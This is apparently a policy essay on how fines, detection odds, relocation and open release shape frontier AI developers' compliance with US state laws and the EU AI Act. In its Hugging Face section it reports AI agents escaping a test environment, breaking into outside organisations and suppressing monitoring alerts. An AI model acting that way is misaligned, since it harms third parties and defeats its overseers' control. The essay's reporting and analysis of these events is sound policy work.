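Leaving also costs the same regardless of how many rules the developer escapes. If the state passes four rules like this one, each costing the leader $1 billion, complying with all of them costs $4 billion and the leader leaves. No single rule would make the leader leave, so a regulator that assessed them one at a time would not predict the departure.

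### When a higher fine increases total harm

A higher fine doesn't push out a developer that already complies, because complying was already its cheapest option. It affects only violators, and among them only those with some alternative that costs less than the new expected penalty. Suppose that a share a of violators moves to compliance and a share b moves to open release. If h_comply, h_violate and h_release are the average harms that a developer causes in each case, total harm falls only if

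a(h_violate − h_comply) > b(h_release − h_violate).

A higher fine increases total harm if the new releases add more harm than the new compliers avoid. Suppose ten violators each cause $200 million of harm while keeping their models closed. Each would cause $20 million if it complied and $500 million if it released its model. A higher fine makes three of them comply and two release. The three that comply avoid $540 million of harm, but the two that release add $600 million, so total harm rises by $60 million even though more companies obey the law.

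If release is no more harmful than the violation, the right side is zero or negative and any new compliance is a net gain. That could be true of a weak model when similar ones are already public. Departures add a similar term, b′(h_leave − h_violate), to the right side. A developer that moves abroad and serves the same customers may do about the same harm as before, but the state loses some of its power over the developer's later conduct.

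The harm from release also depends on who takes over the safety work. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modelled the developer of a general-purpose AI system and a specialist company that adapts the system for a particular use. When a weak safety requirement applied only to the specialist, the finished product could be less safe than with no requirement, because the developer could cut its own safety spending, knowing that the specialist would still have to reach the legal minimum. Well-chosen requirements on both companies avoided this. Open release may have a similar effect if it takes the developer outside a rule that still binds the companies adapting its model.

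A higher fine can even increase the number of violations when offenders can pay to avoid punishment, as Nussim and Tabbach show. Relocation is one way this could happen. Suppose a developer would gain $60 million by breaking one rule and $20 million by breaking each of two others. Each violation carries a 25 per cent chance of a $100 million fine, or an expected fine of $25 million, so the developer breaks only the first rule and expects to come out $35 million ahead. For $55 million it could move abroad and cut the chance of a fine to 5 per cent per violation. It could then profitably break all three rules, but it would expect to come out only $30 million ahead, so it stays. If the state doubles the fine, staying is worth $10 million and moving is worth $15 million, so the developer moves and breaks all three rules.

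This is a problem of marginal deterrence, because the fine for the lesser violation has made the more harmful choice relatively cheap. The obvious remedy is to penalise release itself. Adding slightly more than $60 million to the follower's release cost would bring it above $100 million and make compliance the cheapest option. A public release is easy to detect, so a fine of about that size might be enough, even though the $500 million fine failed. But the law would have to forbid the release, and the state would have to be able to collect the fine.

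If the fine for the more harmful act is already as high as it can be, the state may do better to lower the fine for the lesser one. Polinsky and Shavell consider offenders who can each choose between two harmful acts. The best fine for the lesser act is then below the usual level, harm divided by p, because a lower fine draws some offenders away from the worse act. It also leads some people who would otherwise have obeyed to commit the lesser act, but if the reduction is small, their gains roughly equal the harm they do, so society loses little. By this reasoning, a state with no effective penalty for release might prefer to set the follower's expected penalty at $30 million instead of $300 million. The follower would still break the monitoring rule, but it would not release its weights.

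The state can also act before a company avoids punishment. In *Controlling Avoidance*, Tabbach and Nussim compare punishing avoidance afterwards with regulating it in advance, for instance by taxing it, and find that advance regulation reduces the incentive to avoid where it is feasible. Whether it is feasible for AI depends on whether the developer relocates or releases its model. A state can tax the sale of a relocating company's buildings, but a developer can release a model by uploading a file, which involves no sale to tax.

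### Disappearing defendants and judgment-proof companies

Exits can also reduce the penalty a company expects if it breaks the rule. A disappearing defendant never reaches court, whatever its assets, while a judgment-proof company comes to court but cannot pay the full sanction. Economists used to treat these as the same problem because they have the same effect on how much care a company takes in the simplest models. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan showed in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* that the effects differ in other circumstances. A chance of disappearing reduces every expected payment by the same proportion, while limited assets cap the payment.

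The difference matters most for precautions that limit the damage from an accident instead of making one less likely. Suppose a developer's model has a 10 per cent chance of causing a serious incident, and the developer must pay for the damage. A system that detects misuse and shuts it down quickly costs $100 million and would reduce the damage from $5 billion to $1 billion. The system saves a rich developer $400 million in expected damages, so the developer buys it. If that developer has only a 50 per cent chance of ever reaching court, the system still saves it $200 million, which is enough to justify buying it.

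By contrast, a developer that always ends up in court but has only $1.5 billion goes without the system, even though it could pay the smaller damages it would owe with the system in full. Without the system, an incident would take everything the developer owns, an expected loss of $150 million. With it, the developer expects to pay $100 million in damages plus $100 million for the system, or $200 million in total.

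Limited assets and a chance of escaping court can weaken deterrence more together than either does alone. A developer with $2.5 billion buys the system if it is certain to reach court, because its expected cost is $200 million with the system and $250 million without it. If the chance of reaching court is only 50 per cent, those costs fall to $150 million and $125 million, so it does not buy the system. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan also found cases in which the two problems partly cancel out. A company whose assets roughly match the harm it could cause may spend too much on preventing accidents, because it cannot later lose that money to victims. A chance of escaping court reduces this overspending.

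The remedies differ too. A higher fine can make up for the chance that a defendant disappears, but not for limited assets or for a company that is certain to stay out of reach. Insurance can help with limited assets, but *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that it has to be compulsory because a judgment-proof company gains nothing by insuring against damages it would never pay. The paper adds that large firms can be judgment-proof too, which matters for AI because the damage from one incident could exceed the assets of even a very valuable developer.

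Relocation mainly creates a disappearing-defendant problem, because courts in the old jurisdiction may be unable to bring the company before them. If the company leaves a data centre behind, the state may be able to seize that data centre, but the company is then judgment-proof against any penalty above its value. A developer that has always operated from abroad, like the Shenzhen company with French users, raises the same two problems.

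Market withdrawal alone creates neither problem. The developer no longer breaks the rule in that market, and because it hasn't moved, the state can still pursue it for anything it did before.

After an open release, the developer is still easy to find, but people who misuse downloaded copies may disappear. The developer may also escape some liability because victims can't prove that its model was involved. A fraud victim, for example, may be unable to prove which of several similar public models the fraudster used. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan treat difficulty in proving causation as a form of the disappearing-defendant problem. If victims of a major disaster can prove causation, the developer may still be judgment-proof, because the damage may be more than it can pay for.

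### Regulators that fear a departure

A developer's threat to leave can weaken enforcement even if it never goes. Suppose a regulator believes there is a 10 per cent chance that the leading developer will leave if it brings a case, and that the departure would cost the state $5 billion in taxes and jobs. The expected loss from bringing the case is $500 million. If the case would prevent only $400 million of harm, the regulator has a reason not to bring it.

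If the regulator drops a third of its cases for this reason, the leader's chance of a fine falls from 45 to 30 per cent and its expected penalty falls from $1.35 billion to $0.9 billion. The leader then stops complying. It would not have left, because leaving would cost it $3 billion, but the regulator doesn't know that figure and the leader has an incentive to understate it.

American pollution regulators seem to have treated steel plants in roughly this way. Deily and Gray (1989), in *Enforcement of Pollution Regulations in a Declining Industry*, followed 49 plants from 1977 to 1986, when the industry was in steep decline and many plants closed. They used features such as size, age and location to estimate each plant's probability of closing, then examined how many enforcement actions it received. Plants received 5 per cent fewer actions for every ten-percentage-point rise in that probability.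 A plant that employed a 10 per cent larger share of local workers received 2.2 per cent fewer actions.

The regulators had some reason to worry, since a 10 per cent rise in expected enforcement raised a plant's probability of closing by 4.3 percentage points. But leniency also had a drawback, because Gray and Deily (1996) found in later work on steel plants that more enforcement led to more compliance.

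However, these plants were failing, and the study did not measure whether their owners threatened to close them. Regulators may have seen little point in making a plant buy expensive equipment shortly before it shut. But concern about jobs seems to better explain why likely closure reduced enforcement only in counties with unemployment above 7.2 per cent.

With AI, governments also worry about losing a technological lead. OpenAI has warned that "regulatory arbitrage" will drive AI development to places with minimal oversight. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes this, partly because China has, since July 2023, required security assessments before companies deploy generative AI models. If the likely destinations also regulate, developers gain less by leaving, and their threats to leave are less credible. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, expects the risk of arbitrage to push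 countries with similar interests towards common rules, although rivalry between governments works against this.

### What could break the model

The model assumes that developers know the numbers, care only about money and decide independently of each other.

Polinsky and Shavell point out that if the state raises the chance of detection from 10 to 15 per cent, behaviour may hardly change until people notice, which might take a year or more. Uncertainty about how strict the regulator is also makes exit less attractive at first, because a developer can't undo a release and so has a reason to wait. An early fine reduces that uncertainty, and may persuade developers with low compliance costs to obey and those with low exit costs to leave.

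Wrongful fines, which weaken deterrence in the standard model, can also make a company leave. Suppose the state raises the leader's expected penalty twentyfold, to $27 billion, and is a tenth as likely to fine an obedient company as a guilty one. Complying then costs the leader $1 billion plus $2.7 billion in expected wrongful fines, or $3.7 billion in total. Leaving costs $3 billion, so the leader leaves even though it was obeying the law.

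Reputation can change any of the numbers. A developer that a court has found careless may lose business customers, which makes breaking the rule more expensive even if the fine is small. If some of the follower's researchers would resign over a dangerous release and replacing them would cost $70 million, the total cost of release rises to $110 million and compliance becomes the cheapest option. Researchers who joined because the company publishes its work would have the opposite effect.

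Managers may also have values that they won't trade for money. One might refuse to publish a dangerous model however much money publishing would save, while another might publish on principle even with no penalty to escape. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out related motives, and that firms may aim for a legal threshold even when the penalty for missing it is minimal, particularly if they expect competitors to meet it.

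Competitors also affect a developer's compliance costs. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race. They responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. Choices in a game are limited evidence about companies with billions of dollars at stake. But if real developers respond similarly, the compliance cost for a developer that is behind depends on what its rivals do. Complying might cost it $100 million if rivals ignore the rule and take its customers, but $30 million if they obey. A fine too small to make it comply in the first case could be enough in the second.

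## The penalties frontier AI developers face

In the example of the two developers, the leader obeyed because breaking the rule carried an expected penalty of $1.35 billion. No American law written for frontier AI sets a penalty close to that. California can fine a company at most $1 million per violation, and New York and Illinois have set similar maximums. The European Union can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual sales, which for the largest developers is hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

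### Four laws and their maximum fines

| Law | Companies liable to a fine | Main duties | Maximum fine | Enforcer | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Providers of general-purpose AI models | For the most capable models: assess and reduce risks, use outside testers, monitor models after release, report incidents. For all: answer the Commission's requests | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission, through its AI Office | Fining powers since 2 August 2026 |
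| California SB 53 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish transparency reports, report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | State attorney general | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same as California | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | State attorney general | 1 January 2027 |
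| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Publish a safety framework and transparency reports, report incidents within 72 hours, hire an independent auditor every year | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | State attorney general | Disclosure filings from 1 January 2027, audits from 1 January 2028 |

The European Commission's *Article 101* allows the Commission to fine a company only if it broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The offences listed in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* include withholding documents, supplying misleading information and denying the Commission access to a model. A developer could therefore owe up to 3 per cent of its turnover for obstructing an inquiry, even if its model was safe.

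A developer that fails to assess its model's risks faces the AI Act's maximum fine of 3 per cent of turnover. The larger figure that people often quote, 7 per cent of turnover or €35 million, comes from Article 99, which Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII* reproduces, and applies to practices that the Act bans outright, such as social scoring.

Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11* explains that the percentage applies to the turnover of the whole corporate group. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, has merged with SpaceX, so the turnover used to calculate a fine on xAI could presumably include revenue from rocket launches.

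The American laws are very similar. An attorney general can seek a penalty if a large developer fails to publish a required document or report an incident, makes a prohibited statement, or breaks its own safety framework. The wording in the New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026) is almost the same as California's, which Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) summarises. Illinois can also fine a developer for skipping its audit, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

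These fines apply only to developers above the $500 million revenue threshold. Illinois, for example, also requires smaller frontier developers to report critical incidents, but it fines only large developers for failing to report. The follower in the earlier example has few paying customers, so it would probably fall below the threshold. In that case, these three states would not have imposed the penalty it released its weights to escape.

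Lawmakers in both California and New York considered much larger fines. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 (Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, that bill would have set fines of up to 10 per cent of computing costs for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones, or up to $50 million and $150 million for a model that used $500 million of computing. New York's maximum fines were originally $10 million and $30 million, but an amendment cut them to $1 million and $3 million (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

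### A million dollars in minutes of revenue

The latest revenue figures for the two leading American developers come from anonymous sources. Axios reported in late September 2026 that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue (its current income projected over a year) was near $70 billion. Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. The OpenAI figure is especially uncertain because a report six weeks earlier put it at just over $40 billion.

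| Developer | Annual revenue | Time to earn $1 million | Time to earn $3 million | Maximum EU fine on that revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $70 billion (unnamed sources) | 7.5 minutes | 23 minutes | $2.1 billion |
| Anthropic | $65 billion (unnamed source) | 8 minutes | 24 minutes | $1.95 billion |
| Smallest developer above the American threshold | $500 million | 17.5 hours | 2.2 days | €15 million |

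Even a large error in these figures would barely change the American comparison. If OpenAI's annual revenue were $40 billion, it would take in $1 million every 13 minutes.

The limit on fines applies to each violation, so ten missing documents could cost a developer $10 million in California. New York sets a higher limit for later violations, so the same ten could cost $28 million there, which OpenAI would earn in three and a half hours.

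The gain from a violation can easily exceed the fine. Suppose a safety test would delay a release by one day and cost OpenAI 1 per cent of that day's revenue, or $1.9 million. A first fine of $1 million would not deter the company from skipping the test, even if it were certain to be caught. The low limit also leaves little room for marginal deterrence, which means setting higher penalties for worse violations. A state can seek a smaller fine for a late document, but the fine for releasing a model that the company's own framework forbids can be at most $1 million higher.

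The European fines are large enough to matter, but rapid growth makes them smaller relative to a developer's current revenue. The maximum depends on turnover in the preceding financial year, so a fine imposed in 2026 would use the figures for 2025. Sherwood News reported, citing OpenAI's chief financial officer, that the company's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025. Three per cent of that is $600 million, which OpenAI would now earn in about three days. Its actual turnover for 2025 was probably lower than $20 billion, since an annualised figure from late in a year of growth overstates the year's total.

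For developers with turnover below €500 million, the €15 million alternative is higher than the turnover-based one. A start-up with €10 million in sales could be fined 18 months of revenue, which may be more than it can pay.

The American fines are also too small to make developers leave. No company would move its researchers or give away its main product to avoid a $1 million fine that it could pay. If these laws drive developers away, it will be because complying with them is expensive, or because customers, investors and courts treat a violation as much more serious than the fine suggests.

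### How likely is a fine?

A developer's failure to publish a required document is almost certain to be detected, because anyone can check whether the document is online. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by failing to publish risk assessments that it had promised, including assessments of the danger of losing control of its models (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). It is less certain that the attorney general will act on such violations.

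It is much harder to see what happens inside a laboratory. OpenAI has claimed that it did not know its agents had attacked another company until the victim told it days later, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, said that companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing and that her officials learned of some incidents from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

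Illinois requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than California's. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), both deadlines start only once the developer has learned enough to believe that an incident occurred. The shorter deadline therefore doesn't help when a company monitors its models badly.

A developer that does know about an incident may also have a reason to keep quiet. The penalty for not reporting it in California is at most $1 million, if the state finds out, while a report could start an investigation that ends in a much more expensive lawsuit. The California Legislature's *SB53 artificial intelligence models large developers* makes reporting somewhat safer by exempting incident reports from the state's public records law. But this means that journalists and researchers, who might notice what the state missed, see only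 an annual summary without company names.

Employees can fill part of this gap, since they see tests that no regulator attends. Developers in California must remind safety staff every year of their right to report dangers. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal fees, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Illinois requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for safety concerns.

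Independent audits should raise the chance of detection further, because an auditor can look for violations that nobody has reported. But only Illinois requires them, starting in 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the developer must hire the auditor. As in financial auditing, an auditor who wants to be rehired the next year has some reason to be lenient.

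Regulators also need staff who can understand what they receive. New York is creating an office that can write detailed rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The EU's AI Office can draw on a panel of independent scientists, who may alert it to a dangerous model. In California, eight state lawyers besides the attorney general put their names to the complaint against OpenAI. Committing that many lawyers to one case suggests that the state could not bring many like it at once.

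Detection is only the first step towards a fine. The Commission's record with another law, the Digital Services Act, gives some idea of how often a fine follows. The Act requires large online platforms to limit illegal content and other risks. Since April 2023, the Commission has opened more than a dozen proceedings under it, reached 20 preliminary findings of a violation and fined three companies, Temu, AliExpress and X (inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*). Three out of 20 is 15 per cent, but the true odds that a finding ends in a fine may be higher, because some cases are still open and one company can receive several findings. The Commission also closes cases without a fine when a company makes concessions, as it did with one against Meta.

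A rough estimate of p for a hidden violation of the AI Act can start from there. If the Commission learns of half of these violations, reaches a preliminary finding in half of those cases, and fines the company in 15 per cent of the findings, p is about 4 per cent. If it learns of 90 per cent, reaches a preliminary finding in 70 per cent of those cases, and fines the company in half of the findings, p is about 32 per cent. Only the 15 per cent is based on any record, and the other numbers are guesses, so the range is more useful than either end.

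With a maximum European fine of $600 million, OpenAI's expected penalty would be between about $20 million and $190 million. At the same odds, its expected penalty for a first violation in an American state would be between about $40,000 and $300,000. If delaying a model for a week would cost OpenAI 5 per cent of that week's revenue, or $67 million, the European fine would deter it from skipping the delay at the upper end of its expected range but not at the lower end. Better detection could therefore change OpenAI's decision in Europe but not in the American states.

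Those figures are also for the maximum fine, which regulators seldom impose. Apple's fine under the Digital Markets Act was about half a day's revenue, while the legal maximum was more than 36 days' revenue. A fine that was the same fraction of the maximum would cost OpenAI about $8 million.

### Challenging the law itself

A company that expects to be fined under a law can ask a court to strike the law down. In April 2026, xAI sued Colorado over Senate Bill 24-205, which was due to take effect on 30 June. Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk's xAI sues US' Colorado over state's new AI law* reports that xAI asked the court to declare the law unconstitutional and block its enforcement. The law is broader than the frontier laws. It requires developers of AI systems used for important decisions, such as hiring, lending and health care, to disclose information and reduce risks.

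xAI's main argument was that the law violated the constitutional right to free speech, both by restricting how developers design their systems and by forcing them to speak on contentious public issues. It claimed that it would have to change Grok to reflect the state's views on diversity. It also complained about the burden of following different rules in every state, and cited White House orders that criticised state-by-state regulation.

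A successful legal challenge reduces the probability of a penalty to zero for every company the law covers, including those that did not help fund the case. A pending challenge also weakens deterrence. If a developer thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a court will strike the law down before any fine is due, its expected penalty falls by 40 per cent. For a company the size of xAI, a lawsuit may also cost less than complying.

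Other developers could adapt the free speech argument against the frontier laws, because those laws also force companies to publish information. The argument might be weaker there, since describing one's own safety tests seems less like voicing a contentious political opinion than following a rule that, according to xAI, dictates how a chatbot should treat diversity. Congress could also remove the state penalties. President Trump's AI advisers want one national framework to replace the differing state rules, and a developer that expects them to succeed has less reason to spend money on compliance now.

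### What followed the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models left a closed testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. California's complaint alleges further intrusions by OpenAI's agents, including into foreign government databases that held sensitive health information. These incidents were an early test of new AI laws on two continents.

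The EU's AI Office began by writing to the major developers to ask about their security, their use of outside testers and how they monitored models on the market. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office judged them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. On 6 November it also asked both companies how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them, which had occurred in Europe and what the companies had since corrected (Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*). Virkkunen described such requests as the usual first step and said that formal investigations were possible later.

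The AI Act may not cover the agents' escapes, which happened during tests. Constantin reports that lawyers believe the Act's research exemption covers testing. If they are right, the Commission can't fine either company for the escapes themselves, however good its evidence. It might still be able to fine a company for answering its questions falsely or incompletely, if it had the power to ask them.

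A US Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that this investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the attack. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the attack in September. The Senate can compel testimony and embarrass a company but cannot fine it.

California went furthest. Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September and sued it on 16 November. He alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, while assuring the public that the tests were under control. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents and answered his subpoenas largely with blog posts and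 other public material. OpenAI replied that it had worked constructively with the state and that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

Hugging Face chose not to sue, according to ABC Color's *California demanda a OpenAI por falta de seguridad de sus modelos* (2026), so the case depended on the state. Victims that need good relations with the large developers may often decide the same way, which makes public enforcement more important.

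The caption of California's complaint cites two older laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. The older laws seem to offer the state stronger remedies. SB 53 provides for a small fine, while Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

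He is also seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026). At that rate, 400 violations would add up to the $1 million that SB 53 allows for a single violation. But if a court counted a million misled users as separate violations, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. The expected penalty under the older law therefore depends mostly on how the court counts violations, which OpenAI could not have known when it planned its tests.

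By mid-November, four months after the attack, none of these inquiries had led to a publicly reported fine, and no regulator had announced one under any of the four laws in the table. This is only weak evidence that fines will never come, because New York's law was not yet in force and investigations can be slow. The FTC took 16 months from opening its Cambridge Analytica investigation to reach a $5 billion settlement with Facebook.

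OpenAI changed its conduct in the meantime. It published technical and independent reports on the attack, put stronger controls on its agents and promised more isolated testing environments, according to the Associated Press and the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). In August it said it had paused part of its training for two weeks, Axios reported. In September it shelved the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters. Postponing a major model probably cost OpenAI far more than the largest fine under SB 53.

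No court or regulator had ordered these changes, so a sanction already imposed cannot explain them. OpenAI may have feared losing customers, or its managers may have been alarmed by what their own models did. It may also have been trying to avoid the lawsuits and stricter laws that seemed likely to follow, in which case the threat of legal action helped bring about the changes. The changes were not completely successful, since OpenAI reported in early October that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts.

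On 29 September, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, NDTV Profit reported, although Trump called it "morally binding". A company that ignores it owes no fine, so F is zero in the standard model. The accord could still matter in a case brought under another law. California argues, in part, that OpenAI misled the public with its assurances about safety. If a developer signed the accord and then dismissed its auditor, a prosecutor could cite this as another broken assurance.

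## Moving the company or its computers abroad

OpenAI could not escape California's lawsuit by moving to Texas, because California is suing over things the company has already done. Relocation can change only which laws apply to a developer's later conduct, and how much it changes depends on what the developer moves. A developer can keep its legal seat, staff, chips, capital and model weights in different places.

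### What each move changes

A company's legal seat is the easiest part of it to move. Anthropic and OpenAI are both incorporated in Delaware and have their headquarters in San Francisco. The seat determines shareholders' rights and directors' duties and affects taxes, but it doesn't matter under California's SB 53, which covers anyone who has trained a large enough model. Moving the seat abroad may not save much tax either, because the United States generally still taxes the company as American if its old shareholders own at least 80 per cent of it after the move.

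Staff are harder to move because they can refuse. Californian courts do not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so a researcher who wanted to stay in San Francisco could join a rival within days. Some might welcome a move abroad, since the foreign-born share of technical staff at leading American laboratories is as high as 70 per cent, according to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026). But many of these people presumably came to the United States for this work. A developer can also hire abroad without leaving, as Anthropic and OpenAI are doing in London (Constantin, 2026, *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why*). A London office brings some staff and property within reach of British authorities, but American authorities can still reach almost everything they could before.

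Chips and data centres are the most expensive things to replace for a developer that relocates. Their location determines which state can inspect them, seize them or cut their power. It can also determine which law applies to training. The photo agency Getty Images sued the developer Stability AI in London for training a model on its pictures, but dropped that claim during the 2025 trial because it had no good evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. The EU has tried to close this gap by stating in the preamble to its AI Act that a company selling a general-purpose model in the EU should respect EU copyright law wherever it trained the model.

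A developer can raise capital abroad, but if it sells shares in New York, it must follow American securities law wherever it is based. A model's weights cost almost nothing to copy to another country. American police could not seize a copy in Vienna, but an American court could still order the company's managers to delete it, and they would probably obey if they lived in the United States.

Moving the company or its computers abroad does not exempt a developer from a law that applies to products sold in a country or region. The EU AI Act, for example, covers companies that offer models in the EU, even if they train them in California. To avoid such a law, a developer would also have to stop serving customers where it applies.

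### Could an American developer leave?

*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues that the president could easily stop a developer from escaping the American government's control altogether, and would not need to ask Congress.

The first obstacle is the Export Administration Regulations, which cover AI chips. The president can tighten them at will. Shipping a chip out of the country counts as an export even if the company still owns it. Smugglers usually get a few thousand chips out at a time, but a frontier developer would need to move millions.

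After declaring an unusual foreign threat, the president can use emergency economic powers to freeze assets and block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. Redwood thinks this would let him stop a departing company from moving its money and model weights. Violators could go to prison. Banks and cloud providers that helped the company would also risk punishment, and nearly every large international bank does business in the United States.

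A company could abandon its American assets and start again abroad with whatever staff were willing to move. Redwood doubts this would work. Most of the computing power that frontier developers use is in the United States, and the US government could press chip makers not to supply the company with new hardware by threatening to cut off their access to American equipment and software. The researchers who moved would probably not remember enough to compete with the laboratories that stayed.

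The emergency powers may be weaker than Redwood suggests, at least for model weights. The statute bars the president from blocking exports of "informational materials", and in 2020 two federal judges relied on that exception when they halted President Trump's first attempt to ban the video app TikTok. It is unclear whether model weights would qualify. Redwood does address another setback, a recent ruling against tariffs that Trump imposed under the same statute. It argues that the tariffs were taxes, whereas blocking a departure would be an outright restriction. That distinction seems sound, since the statute expressly mentions blocking transactions.

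Computing power would be a problem even if Washington let the company leave. *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, by the policy writer Anton Leicht, examines what Europe could offer Anthropic. Europe's shared public supercomputers contain about 57,000 AI chips. Anthropic had about a million Amazon Trainium2 chips coming into service at a campus designed to draw 2.2 gigawatts, plus capacity from Google and a separate $50 billion data centre deal. The EU plans much larger "gigafactories", but none will operate before 2028.

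By those figures, Anthropic would have more than 17 times as many chips as the whole European public network. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because a Trainium2 is less powerful than Nvidia's best chips and Anthropic could also rent private data centres in Europe. But the gap would have to be many times smaller before a quick move looked practical.

The other obstacle Leicht identifies is capital. Anthropic wanted its planned share sale to come before OpenAI's. If it moved, it would have to reassure investors again and then list on an exchange with less money available, while OpenAI went first.

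If a move cost Anthropic only three months of its estimated $65 billion in annual revenue, the company would lose about $16 billion. That is roughly eight times the largest fine the EU could impose on a company with that annual revenue, and 16,000 times California's maximum for a first violation.

### Moving a piece at a time

A developer that wants to avoid one American rule could keep its headquarters in San Francisco and move only its next training run abroad, for example to Malaysia.

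Redwood expects the government to resist gradual departures too. It points to a Biden-era rule, since rescinded, that required companies to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. But the Trump administration has been more relaxed about chip exports, partly because they make other countries depend on American companies. Developers are also already building abroad. Sunnucks reports in *Data center diaspora* that Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced a $15 billion data centre programme in Malaysia the day after the November 2026 midterm elections. Anthropic says in the filing for its share sale that it is looking abroad to "reduce concentration risks" in the United States.

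Safety law does not seem to be the reason. Many of the winning candidates had promised to halt new data centres over their demand for electricity and water, and Goldman Sachs estimates that such moratoriums could delay up to 45 per cent of planned American capacity. One recycling executive quoted by Sunnucks called the trend "diversification, not an exodus".

Overseas data centres could still weaken deterrence later. A developer with several of them can train models outside a country that regulates training, and has less to lose if it leaves. Leicht wants allied democracies to attract enough of these data centres to host a sizeable minority of American developers' computing power. He also warns that the US government could cut off a company that openly defected from the computers it still used in the United States, so a developer that had moved a third of its chips could still lose access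 to the other two-thirds.

Training a model abroad would not avoid California's SB 53, because the law's threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations used, wherever the computer is. The people who designed the training run would probably still work in San Francisco, where the state could question them.

Redwood's argument also depends on the president wanting the company to stay, and it gives good reasons to expect that he would. The White House's 2025 AI plan treats dominance in AI as a matter of national security, the government has bought a tenth of the chip maker Intel, and the departure of a leading laboratory would be front-page news for weeks. But the president alone would decide, and he might exempt a friendly company or use the threat of blocking the move to extract something else.

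If a developer tries to move abroad to escape a safety rule, a president can block the move without enforcing the rule. He may dislike the rule himself, as Trump dislikes state AI laws. If the expected penalty for a violation is still tiny, the developer can stay and break the rule.

### The Pentagon dispute and the June export order

In 2026 the government used some of these powers against a company that had not tried to leave.

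Anthropic held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier developer with models on classified networks. The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful use" of Claude, but Anthropic refused to let the military use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk on 3 March. The Pentagon then ordered its own offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. Anthropic sued in two courts.

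The Commerce Department issued the June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by letter. It often sends companies private letters requiring a licence for certain exports, but these usually concern particular buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes the June letter as unprecedented in its breadth. Some observers suspected that the government had singled out Anthropic because of the Pentagon dispute. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. on the day it announced the shutdown.

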